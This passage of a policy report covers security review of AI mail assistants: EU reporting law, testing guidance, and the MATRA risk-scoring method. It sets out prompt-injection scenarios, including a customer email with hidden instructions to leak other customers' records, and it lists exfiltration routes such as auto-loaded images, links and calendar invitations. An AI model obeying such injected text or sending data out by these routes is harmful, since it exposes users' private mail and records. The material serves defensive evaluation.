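Vendors' own red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, tests for injection far more directly than CASA does. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published results mostly cover how a model performs under chosen test conditions, while customers buy a product that also includes filters, tools, servers and stored tokens. Anthropic told NIST that no agreed way exists to measure how much agent security has improved, which leaves buyers unable to compare products.

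### What EU law requires

The most relevant statute is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain events since 11 September 2026. The reporting platform is live, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

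According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month after the 72-hour notification for an incident.

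The manufacturer must also tell affected users and separately file any report due under the GDPR, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

As far as anyone knows, the reporting duty would have covered none of the six Copilot attacks. The definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) requires "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor", and a researcher who attacks a test account isn't a malicious actor. But theft of a vendor's stored access tokens would probably count as a severe incident.

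Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers an assistant depends partly on how people access it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, says the Act covers apps and browser extensions that users install. It doesn't cover a web application that people reach only through a browser, unless the application supports a covered product. The maker's servers count as part of an installed app if the app can't perform one of its functions without them. A vendor with a phone app will therefore probably have to bring the servers behind it up to the Act's standard, and those servers usually serve browser users too. A vendor that offers the same assistant only through a website could stay outside the Act.

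From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to assess the risks and sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, according to the text in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). Regulators are more likely to apply the vulnerability rule to specific flaws, such as a link that runs a prompt without asking the user, than to mail assistants as a whole. A strict reading would ban every mail assistant, because vendors know that prompt injection sometimes works, but the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment. The Act also requires manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities without delay.

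Under the Commission's guidance, an update can make a product legally new if it materially alters data flows, or adds an interface that outsiders can reach, in a way the risk assessment didn't foresee. A new connector or a new ability to send mail could do both. Manufacturers must also keep checking whether newly discovered threats require them to change their tests.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act doesn't generally require an outside reviewer. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that the Act sorts products into three tiers, which determine how demanding compliance is. Manufacturers of ordinary products can assess their own products. Browsers are on the list of important products, which face stricter assessment, so an AI browser may be reviewed more closely than a mail assistant with the same access.

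The AI Act adds little here, because its security duties apply only to high-risk systems. An assistant that summarises mail isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applications in a recruiter's inbox could be. Even then, the duties for stand-alone systems don't start until 2 December 2027, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

### What official guidance recommends

OWASP, a nonprofit whose lists of common software flaws many developers use, published a new top ten for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection came first for the third edition in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports few recorded cases. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools or permissions than it needs, came third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, the list's founder, advises "assuming AI will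 sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what it can reach.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised developers to limit what a confused model can do, log enough to notice attacks, and reconsider using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic's review of the main NIST documents, in its March 2026 comments, shows a gap in US guidance. The document on secure development of AI models does not cover deployment or operation. The document on incident response defines incidents as events "without lawful authority", and all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. That definition excludes an assistant that deletes the wrong emails while using its permissions correctly. It also excludes a helpful agent with no mail access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.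 A reviewer should test for both, even though neither involves a hostile email.

### Mapping the ways in and out

Suppose a vendor is about to release an assistant that reads mail, sends replies, opens attachments, runs code and remembers facts between conversations. The accounting firm from the earlier example wants to buy it.

The reviewers begin with a data-flow map, a diagram of every place data comes from, passes through and ends up. They mark each point where text from outsiders can enter. These include email bodies and less obvious points such as attachments, calendar invitations, shared chats, links that contain a prompt and the assistant's own memory.

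Next, the testers list every way data could leave the system. They put a unique fake password in the test mailbox and try to get it out by each route. They may tell the model to cooperate, since this stage tests whether the software stops a model that an attacker has already fooled.

| Exit | What the reviewers try |
|---|---|
| Sent mail and drafts | Address a message to a stranger, including through copied recipients and a false reply address |
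| Images and links in answers | Load an image while the answer is still appearing, and through every allowed domain that fetches outside addresses |
| Generated files | Put the marker in a link inside a file, close the chat and wait to see whether a background service visits the link |
| Code sandbox | Run hostile code directly and try to reach the internet, the package store and other users' sessions |
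| Calendar and shared documents | Write the marker into an invitation or file that an outsider can open |
| Memory and logs | Check whether the marker turns up where another session or an unauthorised employee can read it |

Most of these tests repeat something that worked on Copilot or ChatGPT.

### Rating the attacks

A complete list of entries and exits is usually too long to treat every item equally. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding which ones matter and applies it to OpenClaw.

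In one hypothetical scenario, a developer who runs a small online booking service uses OpenClaw to read and answer customer emails. OpenClaw can also run commands and query the customer database, and it takes the developer's instructions over Telegram. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions telling the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out.

The method works as follows:

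1. The reviewers ask the business how bad it would be to lose each asset and rate the impact as low, moderate or high. Leaked customer records rate high.
2. They break the attack into objectives that must all succeed. Here the attacker has to manipulate the model and also get the data out.
3. For each objective, they list the possible routes and rate how likely each is, given the attacker's skill and the existing protections. The objective takes the rating of its easiest route.
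4. The whole attack takes the rating of its hardest objective, because the attacker needs all of them.
5. A table combines likelihood and impact into a score from 1 to 9.

With OpenClaw's default settings, both objectives rate high, so the score is 9. Van hamme and colleagues then run the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access. That blocks the command-line route, but the tool that sends messages runs outside the sandbox, and Telegram automatically loads images in the agent's answers. The easiest remaining route is as easy as before, so the score stays at 9.

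The score falls to 3 only with both a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in the agent's messages. The chance of fooling the model stays high throughout, but the attack gets harder because the attacker has no easy way to get the data out.

The score of 3 looks too low for this example, though, because the agent's job is to answer customers and the attacker is a customer. If the list contains the attacker's address, the agent can put stolen records in an ordinary reply, and if it doesn't, the agent can't do its job. A rule would also have to limit the data in each reply, for instance to the records of the customer who is asking. The paper's own tables also support a higher score, because a route that needs only basic skill rates at least moderate, whatever the protections. With a high impact, a moderate rating gives a score of 6.

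The ratings come from expert judgement, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge, and a 9 doesn't mean three times the danger of a 3. The method is useful for showing which control changes the result. A team that had installed only the sandbox might have assumed it was much safer.

They also rate a case with no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". Customers who have paid lose their bookings. This scores 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database. A mail assistant could make the same kind of mistake when asked to clear out old messages.

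### Attacking the finished product

Reviewers have to find out how often a hostile email fools the assistant, and they should attack the product customers will get. Niu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for running a model inside software the benchmark designers wrote, which leaves out the memory, plugins and scheduling of a real agent. In their own tests, they ran the actual agent platforms and simulated only the outside Google services.

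The combination of model and protection also matters, because a protection that helps one model may do nothing for its successor. In tests, SeClaw helped GPT-5.4 but made Gemini 3.1 Pro less secure in two of the four categories, injection and attacks on stored state.

The testers need their own accounts, several weeks and permission to revise each attack after it fails, because an attacker with a subscription could do the same. Some trials should hide the hostile email among thousands of ordinary ones and rely on the assistant's search to find it. Others should put it directly into the model's context, because attackers have ways to get an email retrieved. Reporting the results separately shows whether the product's security depends on the search missing the email.

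**Memory** must be tested across more than one conversation. Testers can replay the false bank account attack, deleting the email before they ask for a payment in a new session. Anthropic warns that an agent can also corrupt its own memory by saving a mistaken guess and later treating it as fact. Filters on incoming text have already run by the time the agent acts on a saved memory, so reviewers should check that each memory records its source and that users can find and delete it.

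To test how stored access tokens are protected, the reviewers assume that a thief has copied the database. They check whether the tokens are readable, whether they work from another computer, and how long the vendor takes to cancel all of them. They should time the cancellation in a drill on test accounts. Customers of Salesloft's Drift had to replace their tokens in a hurry, and a vendor should have the procedure ready before that happens.

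Then the reviewers test the logs. One of them secretly stages a leak from one of a hundred test accounts. The vendor's incident team isn't told which account and has to find the request, the hostile email, the assistant's action and where the data went. If the team can't, the vendor couldn't confidently tell customers whether a real attack had happened or meet its reporting duties. The logs shouldn't record everything, though, because they may then contain passwords and private mail. Niu and colleagues list log files among the places where credentials can leak.

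### Release in stages, retesting and withdrawal

Anthropic first released Claude in Chrome to about a thousand paying subscribers, strengthened the product's safeguards after watching real use, and then opened it to all paying users. In March 2026, the company still called it a research preview.

A small release is good at revealing ordinary faults, such as an assistant that emails the wrong person, but much worse at revealing attacks. If criminals attacked one mailbox in 10,000 each month, a thousand users would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an attack in that time. The vendor can compensate by sending test attacks to volunteers during the trial.

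A new model, tool, connector or filter can invalidate earlier test results, and so can adding one domain to the list the browser may load images from. The marker tests are easy enough to automate and run before every update. Weeks of attacks by skilled people take too much work for that, so a vendor would reserve them for a new model or a new ability to act. Connectors on other companies' servers need a regular check even when the vendor has changed nothing.

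The vendor should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw a feature, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. Reasonable conditions would include these:

- If the marker gets out without the user's approval in a test, the vendor closes that exit before release.
- If a real account leaks, the vendor switches off the exit within hours and cancels the tokens involved.
- If a researcher reports a zero-click leak that the vendor can't repair within, say, 30 days, it disables the feature or tells customers how to disconnect it.
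- If the incident team can't find a staged leak in the logs, the release waits.

These measures only work if engineers can shut off one route by which data leaves the assistant and keep the rest running. The person who decides shouldn't have a stake in the product's sales.

### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose the testers send 3,000 hostile emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result, set the probability of 3,000 failures in a row equal to 5%:

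(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

If 3,000 attempted attacks all fail, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for the success rate is about 0.1%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a million attack emails would produce about 1,000 successes. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a success.

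This assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 emails are 30 different texts, each sent 100 times, and each text either always works or never does. The testers have then made only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is 9.5%. A report of "3,000 attempts, no successes" should state how many different attacks there were.

After the vendor repairs the model, reviewers need to test it with attacks the vendor hasn't seen. Suppose testers find five attack emails that work and the vendor trains the model against them. If none of the same 3,000 emails succeeds in a second run, the result mostly shows that the vendor fixed those five.

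Even with perfect sampling, the formula covers only attacks like those in the test. Future attackers will try many emails, keep what works and copy one another, rather than pick at random from the testers' collection. In January 2025, the US government's AI institute at NIST reported that the best existing attack hijacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, while the best new attack its testers wrote did so in 81%. The model was the same in both cases, so an estimate of 1,000 successes per million could be far too low.

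Reviewers would report their results more honestly if they stated the effort behind failed attacks as well as the rate. For example, they could report that five skilled testers worked for two weeks each, with these tools and this much access, and found no leak. A cleverer attacker might still succeed, but a buyer could judge whether a criminal would put as much effort into attacking the mailboxes in question.

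### Who should do the review

Vendors have the strongest practical case for doing the review themselves. They can test every build, see their own filters and servers, and run automated attackers on a scale that a small lab could hardly match. Anthropic argues that large customers already demand security before they buy, and that detailed rules could lock in a design before anyone knows which works best. If vendors published their results, customers could choose the safer product.

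Customers can't compare vendors' test results without a common measure, and each vendor chooses which attacks to run and which numbers to publish. Microsoft's testing missed all six Copilot attacks, although this record is lopsided because the public doesn't hear about flaws the company found and fixed before release. The people who write to a user aren't customers, so the vendor earns little by protecting them.

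A mandatory independent review would help them more. The App Defense Alliance shows that such a review can work, with eight authorised labs and a public register that opened with 45 certified mobile apps. Google already requires small developers to pass an outside assessment before their apps can read Gmail. It would be reasonable to require the same of Google and Microsoft for their own assistants.

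Yearly certification is too slow for AI assistants, because a certificate gives little assurance once the vendor replaces the model, perhaps two months later. A fixed checklist also rewards vendors for resisting last year's attacks. Google's system lets developers choose a lab from the approved list, which may favour lenient labs.

The most promising approach seems to be for an outside lab to concentrate on what changes slowly: the routes by which data can leave, token storage, the sandbox, logs and the withdrawal procedure. The vendor would keep attacking each new model, and the lab would audit the vendor's records. A lab can test whether a route is blocked with reasonable confidence, but it can't do the same for a model's judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* already offer auditors procedures for checking whether an AI application's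 controls work.

Others would go further and forbid the release of risky capabilities until the design separates them. In October 2025, Meta proposed a version of this called the "Rule of Two". An agent working without human supervision should meet at most two of Willison's three conditions for a leak, with the ability to change things and the ability to send data out counted as one condition. This approach is attractive because engineers can read and test a rule enforced by software, instead of estimating a success rate from thousands of emails.

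However, a mail assistant meets all three conditions, so the rule would require a person to supervise it. Strict separation also prevents the assistant from finishing many tasks, and some users would switch to an open-source agent that nobody reviews. It makes more sense to ban particular combinations of actions, such as reading a stranger's email and then sending data from other conversations to a new address without approval. A ban on everything risky would probably be too blunt.

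The remaining option is to rely on liability and insurance instead of compulsory review, so vendors could release products without waiting for a certificate. Vendors know their products better than any regulator does. If they had to pay for leaks, they would look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and insurers would charge careless vendors more.

According to Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risk than regulators do. It also saves the cost of supervising companies that never cause harm. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue.

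Large vendors of mail assistants could pay damages, and they know more about their products than outsiders do, but lawsuits are an unreliable way to hold them responsible. Victims may never learn that an assistant leaked their mail, EU product liability law doesn't compensate a leak on its own, and contracts cap what customers can recover. Insurers also have little data for setting prices while recorded incidents are rare. They might demand an outside review before insuring a vendor, but they would have a reason to do so only if claims for leaked mail regularly succeeded.
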